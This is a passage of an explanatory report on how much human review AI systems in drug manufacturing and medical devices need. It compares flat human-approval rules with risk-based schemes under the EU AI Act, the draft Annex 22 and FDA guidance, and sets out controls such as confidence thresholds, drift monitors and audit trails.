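The draft only partly supports the flat rule, since it doesn't require a person to review each output of a fully tested model. It is stricter than the flat rule on large language models, which it bars from critical work even if a person decides on every output. The drafters evidently didn't think human review was enough to make these models acceptable, although they are reconsidering the exclusion. For the 2026 workshop, EMA asked experts whether human-in-the-loop oversight is sufficient to ensure accuracy, traceability and accountability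 once guardrails are in place.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will add a second set of rules on human oversight for medical devices. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an assessment by an outside body. Most medical-device software that needs a notified body's certificate meets that test, including the retina software from the earlier example. EU medicines law is not on the Act's list of product laws, so a model that sorts vials in a drug factory would normally fall under the GMP guide instead.

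Article 14 requires the developer to design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. According to the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny;
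- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- stop it, with a "stop" button or something similar, so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

None of this requires a person to approve each output. The oversight has to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The developer can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the hospital to carry out, or both. A device at ISPE's stage 3 or 4 could therefore comply, if hospital staff can monitor, override and stop it.

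The same article requires human checks on individual outputs when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, except in policing, migration, border control and asylum where the law considers this requirement disproportionate. The article has no such rule for diagnosis or treatment. Anyone who wants a human decision on every critical medical output can cite Article 14 for the principle that people must stay in control, but has to find the duty to check each output elsewhere.

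These duties don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives start dates of 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products and 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, moved the date for products from 2 August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It also removed AI in machinery from the direct scope of Article 14 and left the equivalent requirements to the machinery rules. Medical devices got no such exemption, as the law firm Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms.

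Two other provisions could reduce the effect on devices. If a manufacturer lawfully puts at least one unit of a device on the market before the deadline, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties unless the design changes significantly. The Commission may also limit specific requirements, including those of Article 14, where a product law such as the medical-device rules already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers, so a device maker planning for 2028 doesn't yet know exactly which oversight duties it will face.

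### Clinical AI in practice

In many American clinics, people already check everything an AI agent produces. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people in the United States about agentic AI in healthcare. The group included developers, researchers, physicians, a start-up's chief executive and a nurse practitioner. The interviews took place between August and December 2025 and lasted 45 to 60 minutes each.

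Nearly all the study's participants said that current systems need continuing human oversight, especially for diagnosis and other high-stakes decisions. One researcher called the systems "0% autonomous". Another participant described an assistant that helps clinicians program deep brain stimulators, implants that treat disorders such as Parkinson's disease with electrical pulses. It cuts programming from fifteen minutes per patient to five, and a clinician still reviews the settings before they take effect. On this account, a person can keep the decision and still save two-thirds of the time, though the study does not report how often the clinician finds a mistake.

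Many of their reasons concerned liability. A professor of biomedical engineering said that surgeons may distrust a tool because they are the ones "on the hook" if something goes wrong. The chief executive, whose company sells healthcare AI, argued that society has no framework for letting a system that is sometimes wrong act alone in a high-stakes setting. He also expected that if AI put patients' histories into permanent records with no human check, the mistakes would severely affect lives once there were enough patients. He was applying the earlier argument about rare errors to paperwork that many people would call low-risk.

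The study is useful for the reasons it reports, but it can't show how common the practice is. Most participants worked in academic medical centres, technology companies or research institutions, and the paper lists only two as clinical end users, one of them a medical student. Few spoke for hospital managers, regulators or patients. The researchers relied on what people told them and did not watch anyone work. Their statement that fully autonomous AI does not exist in clinical care is also too broad if it covers closed-loop devices, since Rokach counted 125 trials of automatic glucose control alone. The statement fits agents built on language models better.

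Aránguiz Dias and colleagues are less comfortable with this arrangement than their interviewees' caution might suggest. They describe an "accountability vacuum" in which developers call their product a mere tool, hospitals point to the vendor's promises, and the clinician carries the liability. They note that under US malpractice law, a doctor can be held responsible for following a harmful recommendation or for ignoring a helpful one. Supporters of the flat rule could reply that somebody has to answer to the patient, and that a named clinician is better than nobody. But if the clinician could not realistically have spotted the error, the arrangement gives the patient someone to blame without making the treatment safer.

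### Reviewers who can't see the error

These rules give someone the duty to review, but neither they nor the interviews show what share of errors a reviewer catches. Estimating that share requires evidence about how people work with AI.

At Purolea, the duty could have failed even if someone had carried it out. The owner didn't know that the law required process validation, so if she had read and signed every document her agents wrote, she would probably have approved a set with the same gap. Hubmayr likewise writes that nobody at the firm knew GMP well enough to recognise the errors. The FDA's condition for restarting partly deals with this by requiring the reviewer to be an authorised member of the quality unit, and the agency also wants an outside consultant to help.

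Knowing the rules isn't always enough either. Even if the quality team at Bhandari's client had read each deviation more carefully, it might not have noticed that the tool underrated a whole site. A different clause of the draft Annex 22 addresses this problem more directly by having the manufacturer divide the test data into subgroups where relevant, for example by geographical site.

Supporters know that reviewers can come to trust AI output too much. Hubmayr describes this automation bias and recommends training reviewers to stay sceptical of convincing output, and the AI Act calls for them to remain aware of the problem. Neither offers evidence that training or awareness helps reviewers catch more errors.

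A supporter can answer that even a mediocre reviewer catches some errors. That argument holds if the company builds and tests the model as carefully as it would without a reviewer. The draft Annex 22 does not require this, so the reviewer's catch rate matters much more under it.

The supporter can also argue that accountability matters however many errors human approval catches, but a company can make someone accountable for a system's results as a whole. For example, under the rules that Purolea broke, a US drug manufacturer may accept a supplier's test results for an ingredient if it does at least an identity test itself and confirms the supplier's reliability at appropriate intervals. The manufacturer stays fully responsible for the ingredient without repeating every test. Someone could similarly answer for an AI subsystem by checking its reliability regularly instead of approving each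 output.

Periodic checks can't stop the first bad output. If a model prescribes a fatal dose, next month's trend report comes too late for that patient. This is the best reason to require a human decision beforehand, and it applies most clearly where errors are grave and irreversible and the reviewer has the time and information to judge each case. A Qualified Person who certifies a few batches a day can study the records of each one. A contaminated vial can also kill, but nobody can examine every vial that closely on a line that fills hundreds a minute.

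## The case for setting the level by risk and context of use

A company can set the amount of human checking for each use of AI according to how much harm a wrong output could do and what else would catch it, rather than apply a flat rule. It might then have a person approve every dose adjustment but check only a sample of the journal articles that an AI has screened out.

One reason to set the level by risk and context of use is that reviewers have limited time. Suppose a drug safety team has 500 hours a month to check 10,000 AI-processed reports. If it checks them all, each gets three minutes. If 9,000 of the reports concern mild, well-known side effects, the team could check one in 20 of those and all of the other 1,000, with about 20 minutes for each report checked. The gain depends on someone sorting the reports correctly first.

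Medicines regulators accepted this reasoning long before they had to deal with AI. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies write common guidelines, issued Q9, its guideline on quality risk management, in 2005. The current version, published in the US as the FDA's *Q9(R1) Quality Risk Management* (2023), recommends matching the effort, formality and documentation of risk management to the level of risk. It also recommends treating a shortage of a medicine as a possible harm to patients. So a check that slows a filling line or discards good vials can put patients at risk as well as cost money.

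In *Implementing AI Solutions In GMP While Managing Risk* (Pharmaceutical Online), Arif Azad, a director of engineering validation at Pfizer, applies Q9 to AI. He would allow lighter controls for a tool that only organises information, but would start with a human in the loop for one that reviews batch records or drafts GxP documents.

### Question, context of use and model risk

The FDA's January 2025 draft, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making*, contains the most detailed US method for rating an AI use. A company follows seven steps to show that a model's output can be trusted for one particular purpose. The first three establish how risky the use is. In the other four, the company plans its tests, runs them, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough.

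The draft applies to AI that produces information for regulatory decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. Those decisions include the steps a manufacturer takes to comply with GMP. The draft excludes drug discovery. It also excludes internal work such as drafting a submission, if that work doesn't affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of study results.

In step 1, the company writes down the question the model will help answer. In step 2, it defines the context of use, meaning the model's specific role and scope in answering that question. This definition must cover how the company will use the output and whether it will also rely on other evidence, such as laboratory tests or animal studies.

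In step 3, the company assesses model risk by combining two ratings:

- **Model influence** is how much the model's output counts relative to the other evidence behind the decision.
- **Decision consequence** is how bad the outcome is if the decision is wrong. The FDA recommends considering both the severity of the harm and its probability.

Model risk rises with either the model's influence or the consequence of a wrong decision. The company has to rate the two independently, and it rates the consequence without regard to how it uses the model, so it can't justify a low consequence rating by saying that an operator would probably notice a mistake. The operator's check may lower the model's influence, but a wrong decision would be just as harmful.

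Model risk in this sense depends on how a model is used, not on the model itself. The same neural network could be low-risk in one factory and high-risk in another that has stopped doing a laboratory test.

The rating then determines how much evidence the company must provide. For some low-risk models, the FDA may ask for minimal information. For a high-risk model, it may ask for everything on its list, including the model's inputs, architecture and training data, as well as information not on the list. High-risk models should also meet stricter performance thresholds. The agency says the level of oversight should match the risk too, but it doesn't specify how many human checks each rating requires.

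The FDA does not seem to have finalised the framework, which its page on AI in drug development still listed as a draft in mid-2026. Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported in July that the commissioner and the chief AI officer had left. The acting commissioner called AI a top priority, but Tala Fakhouri, a contact listed in the draft, told Bilodeau that it was unclear who was leading the agency's AI work.

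The drug centre plans a supplement on software assurance for AI-based systems in drug manufacturing and clinical investigations, as Eglovitch reported in *CDER plans new guidance on AI, electronic safety report submissions, and more* (2026). Readers may need to search for such guidance under "super intelligence", because an executive order now has federal agencies use that term in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the FDA (2026).

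### The FDA's two examples

The first example is a clinical trial of "Drug A", which can cause a life-threatening reaction. In earlier trials, every participant stayed in the clinic for 24 hours after a dose. The results showed that some people were at low risk, so the company now wants a model to identify them from baseline characteristics and laboratory values so they can go home after dosing.

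The model alone would determine which participants are at low risk and don't need to stay in the clinic, so model influence is high. The consequence of an error is also high, because someone wrongly classed as low risk could have the reaction far from proper treatment. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high. If 200 people were sent home and the model was wrong about 1% of them, two people would have the reaction outside the clinic.

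The company could reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence. For instance, a doctor could assess each participant before seeing the model's answer, and anyone whom either the doctor or the model classified as at risk would stay. This would lower the model risk, even though the model would be the same and the consequence rating would still be high.

The second example, from manufacturing, is "Drug B", an injectable medicine in vials that hold several doses. A camera system with an AI model checks the fill level of every vial, and the question is whether the vials meet the specification for volume. Too little liquid could stop a nurse from drawing up the labelled amount, or lead staff to combine several vials for one dose. The FDA rates the consequence of such medication errors as high.

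Before release, however, the manufacturer also measures the volume in a representative sample from each batch. Because the model isn't the only basis for releasing the product, the FDA rates the model's influence as low. Low influence and high consequence give a medium model risk.

### The vial system at stages 1 to 4

The FDA doesn't use ISPE's autonomy stages, and its example leaves open whether the camera system rejects vials by itself or only alerts an operator. The table below extends the example to four possible arrangements, using the FDA's rating categories. The FDA did not assign these ratings.

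| Arrangement | With the sample test | Without the sample test | Evidence the company would owe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1: the system runs beside the existing checks | No influence | No influence, though the process has lost a check | Records good enough for a later comparison |
| Stage 2: an operator confirms each result | Low influence, medium risk | Influence depends on how independently the operator looks; medium to high risk | Tests of the model; without the sample test, also proof that operators catch its errors |
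| Stage 3: the system sorts vials and an operator can step in | Low influence, medium risk | High influence, high risk | Without the sample test, stricter pass marks and full documentation |
| Stage 4: the system sorts vials and calls an operator when it crosses a limit | Low influence if the sample test is strong; at least medium risk | High influence, high risk | As at stage 3, plus tests of the limits |

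The consequence is high in every row, so the risk of a system with any influence can't fall below medium, however many checks the company adds.

Removing the operator's confirmation moves the system from stage 2 to stage 3. Removing the sample test leaves the stage unchanged but can raise the risk just as much. If operators confirm whatever appears on the screen, a stage 2 system without a sample test may even be riskier than a stage 3 system with a good one. A company therefore can't work out how much evidence it needs from the stage number alone. A manufacturer would normally need the FDA's agreement before dropping a release test for an approved product.

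At stage 4, a limit based on a confidence threshold adds little independent evidence about a vial, because the score comes from the same model. A separate scale that weighs every vial would add much more, and a company could reasonably count it when rating the model's influence.

The low influence rating in the FDA's example also depends on the kind of failure. Suppose the laboratory measures 50 vials from each batch. If a worn pump has underfilled one vial in five, the sample will almost certainly include at least one of them. If a sporadic fault has underfilled one vial in 500, the chance is only 1 − 0.998⁵⁰, or about 10%. The sample test therefore provides strong additional evidence about the worn pump, but the camera is nearly the only check for the sporadic fault, so its influence there is high. A careful company would rate influence separately for each kind of failure.

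### How much risk to accept

After rating a risk, someone has to decide whether it is acceptable. Risk tolerance is the amount of risk an organisation will accept with its controls in place.

Q9 defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Under the FDA's edition, a team starts by asking what might go wrong, how likely it is and how serious the result would be. It then compares the answers with the company's criteria. If the risk is too high, the team reduces it and assesses it again, and it later reviews the decision in light of new events. The guideline has no universal figure for acceptable risk. A company that uses words such as "high" and "medium" instead of numbers should define them in as much detail as possible.

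For example, a factory might fill two million vials a year and put the wrong volume in one of every 1,000, or 2,000 vials in total. If the camera system misses 2% of those, 40 faulty vials will pass, which is more than the limit of ten the company set beforehand.

The company could improve the model until it misses only 0.5% of faulty vials, or repair the filling equipment so that only one vial in 4,000 is faulty. It could also add a second check, by a person or a scale, that catches three-quarters of the faulty vials the camera misses. Any one of these changes would reduce the expected number of undetected faulty vials to ten. Risk tolerance determines the result the company must reach, but the company can choose how to reach it.

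That freedom has legal limits. Under Q9, a company must not use risk management to justify a practice that regulations or guidance would otherwise make unacceptable. Purolea's quality unit would still have had to approve procedures even if the company had rated its AI agents as low-risk.

The FDA's *Computer Software Assurance for Production and Quality Management System Software* (2026) sets out a simpler scheme for software that device makers use in production and quality management, including AI tools. This guidance, issued in February 2026, replaced a September 2025 version. It doesn't cover software inside the device. The manufacturer considers how a software failure could compromise the device's safety or quality, then chooses its tests accordingly. The burden of validation should be "no more than necessary to address the risk".

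This scheme divides software functions into two classes, "high process risk" and "not high process risk", as the law firm Hogan Lovells' *FDA finalizes computer software assurance guidance for production and quality system software* explains. Logging complaints or collecting data for later review is generally "not high process risk", according to the software vendor Kneat. Because each function is rated separately, one product may need thorough testing for one feature and much less for another.

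RAPS's *FDA finalizes device production and quality system* reports that commenters had asked the agency to bring the guidance closer to Q9. The difference in method could matter to a company that makes prefilled injector pens, because it may have to rate some software as high or not high process risk and some models by influence and consequence.

Both schemes keep people responsible. Tina Kiang, who directs a regulations division in the FDA's pharmaceutical quality office, discussed the 2025 framework at a conference covered in *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026). She told manufacturers to use influence, consequence and overall model risk to decide how much to test a model before adopting it. She also said that "ultimately, decisions are made by people", and that the quality unit controls how a factory uses AI outputs.

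Her remarks, as reported, don't settle whether a person has to approve each output or whether regular checks on the system would be enough.

### Moving up the stages and back down

A company doesn't have to choose one arrangement for the life of a system. Erdmann and colleagues describe a path in six steps from parallel running to self-control:

1. The company runs the AI beside the existing process, which corresponds to today's autonomy stage 1.
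2. The AI takes over the process with a locked model, and people check every output. The company introduces stricter technical and functional tests. This is stage 2.
3. People stop checking every output. The company may add sample checks if the process is critical enough. This is roughly stage 3.
4. After gaining experience with the system, the company lets it signal when it needs retraining.
5. Retraining becomes more automatic, but a person still approves the activation of each new version.
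6. The system controls its own operation within set limits, which is stage 4.

Only steps 3 and 6 withdraw human checking. Steps 4 and 5 change how the model is updated but not how its outputs are checked. The paper calls for "sufficient experience" before step 4 but doesn't define it or give an error rate at which a company may move on.

Erdmann and colleagues want companies to keep reassessing a system's position, using validation results, monitoring after launch and updated risk assessments. If a company identifies a new risk, it can also restore human control and reduce the system's autonomy. For example, a factory might switch to glass vials with a thicker base, which makes the liquid appear higher to the camera. Operators could then go back to confirming every result until engineers had retested the model on the new glass.

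A factory can't return to stage 2 right away if it has moved its inspectors to other jobs or if they haven't judged a vial for two years. A company that relies on being able to go back has to keep paying for training and staff it seldom needs.

The reassessment also includes the business case. A company may expand a system's autonomy partly because checking costs too much, so the same review can weigh savings against safety. Azad recommends that the company settle more of the conditions before routine use by defining the system's data sources, model version, review process, monitoring, exception handling and eventual retirement.

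### What a system can do and what it may do

*Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), by a team at ExxonMobil, proposes separate scales for what an AI agent is technically able to do (C1 to C5) and what the organisation allows it to do (A1 to A5). The separation matters because suppliers regularly release more capable models, and a company may be tempted to let each new version do more. The team wants companies to treat agents like employees, who may be able to place an order but still need a manager's signature.

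Reviewers first rate the agent's capability, which sets the highest level of permission they can consider. They then decide whether the risk at that level is acceptable, based on the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the action, and who is accountable. If it isn't, they consider a lower level. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the agent acts only when a person calls on it, the company has to redesign the application before deploying it.

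The paper describes two systems in use. One finds and repairs gaps in data from drilling sensors. The team rated it C4 because it can plan several steps towards a goal, but allowed it only A3. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other data, so a person supervises the work and approves the consequential actions. Staff can compare the results with reliable records and usually undo a repair.

The other system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year. It has capability C3 and permission A2, which limits it to giving advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record, and a company can't easily undo a wrong choice of equipment after installing it in a well. The team lets this agent do less because its errors are harder to detect and reverse.

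The two scales also make it easier to reduce a system's autonomy. If conditions change, the company can lower the data agent from A3 to A2 without reassessing its capability. An upgraded model would keep its old permission level until someone decided to raise it.

The ceiling works badly for simple systems. *Separating Capability from Permission* rates a pattern-recognition model C1 and limits its permission to A1. A vial classifier would also be C1, yet ISPE's specialists consider automated inspection a natural fit for stage 4. A narrow model that does one job reliably may be safer to leave unsupervised than an agent that can plan a whole workflow. The paper also says that a less capable system might get more freedom within a tight scope, which is hard to reconcile with its ceiling. Medicine could rate capability and permission separately without adopting the ceiling, and use test results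 to decide how much freedom a narrow model gets.

The paper presents the two deployments as evidence that its framework manages risk effectively, but it reports no error counts or comparison with another method. The cases illustrate how reviewers reached their decisions, but we can't tell from them whether those decisions prevented harm.

### Ratings depend on judgement

All of these methods require someone to decide whether an influence is low or a risk is acceptable. The FDA acknowledges that assessing model risk involves "subject matter expertise and judgment". Two teams could disagree about how serious an underfilled vial is, because one might picture a nurse opening a second vial and the other a patient who gets too little medicine in an emergency.

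The drug industry's record with Q9 gives reason to worry. PharmTech's *Shining a Light on the Long Shadow of Subjectivity* recounts that ICH revised the guideline after well over a decade of use, partly because risk assessments were too subjective. In its business plan, ICH predicted that better control of subjectivity could reduce quality defects and recalls, according to RAPS's *ICH releases revised Q9 guideline*. Companies were rating familiar equipment and processes then, and they have much less experience of how AI models fail.

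Companies also have a motive to rate risk low, since a lower rating means less testing and fewer reviewers. They can take a use outside the FDA's 2025 draft by classifying it as internal work. A firm like Purolea might have described its agents as drafting tools, even though the agents wrote the quantities for every batch. The FDA's condition about patient safety and drug quality should prevent this, but the firm is the first to judge whether the condition applies.

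The wording of the question can also lower the rating. "Do these vials meet the specification?" clearly has a high consequence. "Which vials should an operator look at first?" can have the same consequence, although it sounds harmless, because the model in effect accepts any vials the operator never gets to.

Influence may be the easiest rating to distort. On paper, the deviation tool at Bhandari's client had limited influence because people made each decision, but they never overruled the tool. Counting a person's approval as independent evidence assumes they would have noticed an error.

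Some of the rules above limit these manoeuvres. Rating consequence without regard to the model's use prevents a company from counting the same safeguard twice. Q9 calls for teams from several disciplines, openly stated assumptions, and managers who take responsibility for minimising subjectivity. The FDA strongly encourages companies to discuss their risk ratings with it early, which gives someone without a stake in the project a chance to object.

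That outside check doesn't apply to every use. In side-effect monitoring, companies generally keep the relevant documents themselves and show them to the FDA on request, such as during an inspection. By then the system may have been processing reports for years. The manufacturer likewise makes the initial decision about risk under the software guidance for device production.

Measurements can replace part of the judgement. If a company plants wrong proposals among real ones and its reviewers accept nearly all of them, the model's influence is high, even if the risk assessment rated it low. If the company writes down its risk tolerance before it sees the test results, it can't quietly adjust the limit to fit them. It could also have two teams rate the same system separately and compare their answers. The ExxonMobil team lists the variation in such judgements as future work.

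Even under a flat rule, someone has to decide which outputs are critical, but a company that dislikes the rule can dispute only that classification. Under a graded scheme, it can also argue about influence, consequence and how much risk to accept, and a small concession on each may be enough to remove a check that patients needed.

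## The case for letting built-in controls replace human checks

Some engineers and laboratory specialists think a person is often the wrong choice for a check that must work thousands of times a day. Reviewers get tired, and two of them may judge the same case differently, while a rule that holds back every result above a limit works the same way every time.

*Designing and validating an autoverification system of biochemical test results* makes this argument for a university hospital laboratory in Turkey, which runs routine tests on about 1,100 blood samples. It describes checking results by hand as slow and subjective, and says fatigue from a long queue may cause errors. The team therefore wrote rules to detect common faults, such as a clotted sample or one contaminated with an additive from another tube.

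ISPE used similar reasoning in October 2025 when it objected to clause 10.5 of the draft Annex 22, under which staff may have to review or test every output of a lightly tested model. It said such requirements could discourage manufacturers from using machine learning. It preferred automated monitoring that alerts experts to anomalies, so they review outputs only when necessary. The comment concerns the burden of review and includes no figures on how many errors either method would miss.

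Neither proposal does away with people. Someone still has to set the limits and deal with whatever the system holds back.

### Controls that protect patients

The table lists the main controls and the human task each one can replace. Sampled review still uses people, but a company usually needs it to check whether the other controls work.

| Control | Human task it replaces | Mainly protects | Draft Annex 22 clause |
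|---|---|---|---|
| Input-range monitor | Noticing that a case is unlike those the model was tested on | Patients | 10.4 |
| Drift monitor | Noticing over weeks that the work has changed | Patients | 10.3 and 10.4 |
| Confidence threshold | Sorting doubtful cases from clear ones | Patients | 9.1 and 9.2 |
| Hard limit on actions | Refusing an absurd instruction | Patients | None specific |
| Independent sensor or test | A second person's check of the same item | Patients | None specific |
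| Periodic retest on a fixed set | An expert trying out the system on known cases | Patients and records | 10.1, after changes |
| Sampled review | Reading every output | Patients | Can supply the answers needed for 10.3 |
| Access control | Watching who handles the system | Records | 6.2, for test data |
| Audit trail | Working out from paper records who changed what | Records | 6.2, for test data |
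| Version control | Confirming that the approved version is running | Records and patients | 10.1 and 10.2 |

**Input-range monitors.** Before launch, engineers record the range of inputs on which they tested the model. For a camera on a filling line, this might include ranges for the brightness and sharpness of the picture and the colour of the liquid. In use, the software checks each new picture against those ranges. If any value is out of range, the software withholds the model's answer and sets the vial aside.

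Under clause 10.4 of the PIC/S draft, the manufacturer regularly monitors whether inputs still fit the intended use. A weekly report could satisfy this, so a company that wants the monitor to replace an operator has to go beyond the clause and check every input. Even then, unusual combinations can get through. For example, the camera's testing may have included dim images and images of amber liquid, but no dim images of amber liquid.

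A **drift monitor** compares groups of inputs to catch changes too gradual to push any single input outside the range. For example, an ageing lamp may slowly darken the pictures. The monitor might calculate the average brightness every hour and alert an engineer when it moves too far from the average during testing. FDA's *Q13 Continuous Manufacturing of Drug Substances and Drug Products* (2023), the US edition of an ICH guideline, recommends detecting drift while a process is still within its specified range, and finding the cause.

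The draft separates two kinds of monitoring. Clause 10.4 covers the model's inputs, which software can monitor without knowing the right answers. Clause 10.3 covers the model's performance, which the manufacturer can monitor only if it has correct answers for at least some cases, from a laboratory test or a person. ISPE asked the drafters to merge the clauses. Its proposed wording would make performance monitoring continual but require input monitoring only "where appropriate", which would weaken input monitoring even though it gives the earlier warning.

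An input monitor might have exposed the faulty deviation tool described in Pharmaceutical Online. By counting words such as "sterile" separately for each site, it could have shown within days that the packaging site's reports lacked them. Counts pooled across all the sites might have hidden the change.

**Confidence thresholds.** Many models attach a confidence score between 0 and 1 to each answer. The software marks any answer that scores below a set threshold as "undecided" and passes it to a reviewer. To choose the threshold, the team runs the model on cases with known answers and counts how many errors fall below each possible value. A higher threshold holds back more errors but also sends more correct answers to reviewers.

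Clause 9.1 has the system log each result's score during testing, where applicable, and the log provides the data for choosing the threshold. Clause 9.2 calls for an appropriate threshold but doesn't require the "undecided" result.

A threshold is useful only if wrong answers tend to get lower scores than right ones. Engineers often check a slightly different property called calibration, which means, for example, that about 90% of the answers a model scores at 0.9 are correct. One common measure is the Brier score, which ISPE recommended to the drafters. It averages (p − o)² over all answers, where p is the model's score and o is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. An answer scored at 0.9 adds 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong, so a lower average is better.

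Good calibration isn't enough, though. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time and gives every answer a score of 0.98. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its errors from its correct answers. A company should also report what share of errors score below its threshold.

One built-in control is a hard limit on what a system can do. Software that adjusts an insulin pump could have a maximum hourly dose that applies whatever the model recommends. A system that files side-effect reports could be unable to delete them or to close a case that mentions a death. These limits are ordinary code outside the model, so engineers can test them like any other software. They stop extreme errors, but a dose twice what a patient needs may still be below the maximum.

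**Independent sensors and tests.** A scale that weighs each vial can check a camera's reading of the fill level. If the camera misses 2% of underfilled vials and the scale misses 5%, and their failures are unrelated, both will miss the same vial in 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.1%, of cases. The benefit shrinks if the failures share a cause. For instance, if both devices take the target volume from the same database, a wrong entry would make both accept the wrong amount.

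The company periodically retests the system on a fixed set of cases with known answers. A static, deterministic model should return exactly the same answers each time, so any difference means something in the software or equipment has changed.

The faults the retest can detect depend on where the cases enter the system. Running stored pictures through the model won't reveal a failing lamp, but sending a set of real vials past the camera may. Neither test shows whether the work has changed, because the set stays the same while new products and new kinds of defect arrive.

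In sampled review, the software picks some cases at random, plus extra cases from small groups such as a minor site, and a person judges them without seeing the model's answers. The company can then estimate the error rate among outputs that nobody else reads. This does little for any one patient, because most errors will be outside the sample.

### Controls that protect records

A factory can keep a complete, unaltered record of a wrong decision, or make a good product while its records are open to tampering. A control that addresses only one of these problems gives an inspector no assurance about the other.

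Access control gives each person only the permissions their job requires. For example, an operator may be able to view results but not delete them. Access control and the audit trail together replace much of the supervision a records room would need, but somebody still has to read the log and ask about odd entries.

Clause 6.2 of the draft Annex 22 applies both controls to test data and allows no copies outside the protected store. Under clause 6.3, the company also records when and how many times it used the data. This matters because a team that keeps adjusting a model after seeing the same test results gradually fits the model to the test, so the final score overstates how well the model will perform on new cases.

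Version control identifies which model produced an output. One common method is to calculate a short digital fingerprint of the approved model file. The system recalculates the fingerprint at start-up and does not run if even one parameter differs. Clause 10.2 calls for effective measures to detect unauthorised changes but does not specify the method.

Clause 10.1 covers authorised changes to the model, the surrounding system, the process, and the physical objects that the model examines. A switch to thicker glass vials would therefore need an assessment, and the company would have to justify any decision not to retest.

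Access control and audit trails also protect the safety controls. Suppose a supervisor with a backlog lowers the confidence threshold from 0.9 to 0.6. Fewer cases reach reviewers, and the dashboard may look better. Without access control and an audit trail, people may never find out why errors have increased.

The wider EU rules are moving in the same direction. GMP Publishing's *EU GMP Guide* describes a proposed revision of Chapter 4 that would make risk-based data governance a core element of documentation. In the US, FDA's 2023 discussion paper *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Manufacturing* warned that constant data exchange between cloud software and factory controls could create security weaknesses and make data harder to trace. A manufacturer whose supplier hosts the model therefore needs access to the supplier's change records as well as its own.

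### A hypothetical comparison with full review

Suppose an AI subsystem produces 10,000 outputs a month and 200 of them are wrong. If people review every output and catch 60% of the errors, 80 errors remain.

In the second, a confidence threshold sends 8% of the outputs, or 800 cases, to human reviewers. These include 140 of the 200 errors. The reviewers have more time for each case and catch 90% of those errors, or 126. They miss 14, and the other 60 errors never reach them, so 74 remain. All these figures are invented for illustration.

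| Arrangement | Cases people read | Errors among those cases | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review, 60% catch rate | 10,000 | 200 | 120 | 80 |
| Threshold, 90% catch rate | 800 | 140 | 126 | 74 |
| Threshold, 60% catch rate | 800 | 140 | 84 | 116 |
| Threshold, scores unrelated to errors, 90% catch rate | 800 | 16 | about 14 | about 186 |

The second arrangement leaves slightly fewer errors and needs 92% fewer reviews. A team that spends 500 hours a month on reviews could spend 12 minutes on each remaining review instead of three and still save 340 hours.

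The number of errors left is E × (1 − c × r), where E is the number of errors, c is the share that the threshold holds back and r is the share of those that reviewers catch. Here c × r is 0.7 × 0.9, or 0.63, slightly more than the 0.60 for full review. If the threshold held back 133 errors instead of 140, the advantage would disappear.

The advantage also depends on reviewers catching a larger share of errors when they see fewer cases. That is plausible, since they have more time and 17.5% of the cases they see are now wrong, instead of 2%. But if they still caught only 60% of the errors they saw, the threshold would leave 116 errors, nearly 50% more than full review. Experiments are needed to show how people's catch rates respond to such changes.

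In the last row, the model gives its errors the same high scores as its correct answers, as might happen when a company starts using it at a new site. The threshold still sends 800 cases to reviewers, so their workload looks normal, but those cases now contain only 16 of the 200 errors, or 8%. Reviewers catch about 14, and the other errors, about 186, take effect.

Full review would still leave 80 errors if reviewers kept catching 60%, but their catch rate might fall. At the packaging site, the tool's classifications looked reasonable to the people who approved them. If reviewers caught only 10% of such plausible errors, full review would leave 180, hardly fewer than with the failed threshold.

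Sampled review could at least reveal the problem. If people also checked a random 5% of the 9,200 outputs above the threshold, they would read 460 more cases. These would include about three errors in a normal month and about nine after the scores failed. The sample would prevent only a few of those errors, but a jump of that size would rarely happen by chance and should prompt an investigation. The company would then have to recheck the outputs that had already taken effect.

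### Process data in place of a final test

For decades, medicines regulators have allowed process controls to replace final checks. The best-known example is parametric release, in which a manufacturer releases a sterilised medicine because the sterilisation cycle met its limits, without testing finished units for sterility. Since 1985, the FDA has accepted this for products sterilised by moist heat, according to its *Submission of Documentation in Applications for Parametric Release* (2010).

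The ordinary sterility test uses only a few units from a batch, and some microorganisms don't grow in the prescribed culture media. It typically detects only major errors that contaminate a large number of units. Stevens-Riley, an FDA microbiologist, notes in American Pharmaceutical Review's *Parametric Release* that the samples must incubate for at least 14 days while the batch waits, and that false positives are common.

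Parametric release relies on the predictable rate at which heat kills spores. Suppose a sterilisation temperature kills 90% of the most resistant spores every minute. After eight minutes, their number has fallen by a factor of 10⁸, so a vial that started with 100 spores has about a one-in-a-million chance of containing a survivor. The FDA says manufacturers can calculate a risk below one in a million for each unit, far lower than any test of 20 vials could demonstrate.

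For each load, the manufacturer records critical parameters such as temperature, pressure and time. It also includes a load monitor, which is a physical, chemical or biological indicator that confirms the load went through the cycle. If any critical parameter misses its limit, the quality unit rejects the load unless the approved application provides for reprocessing, and a passed sterility test can't reverse that decision.

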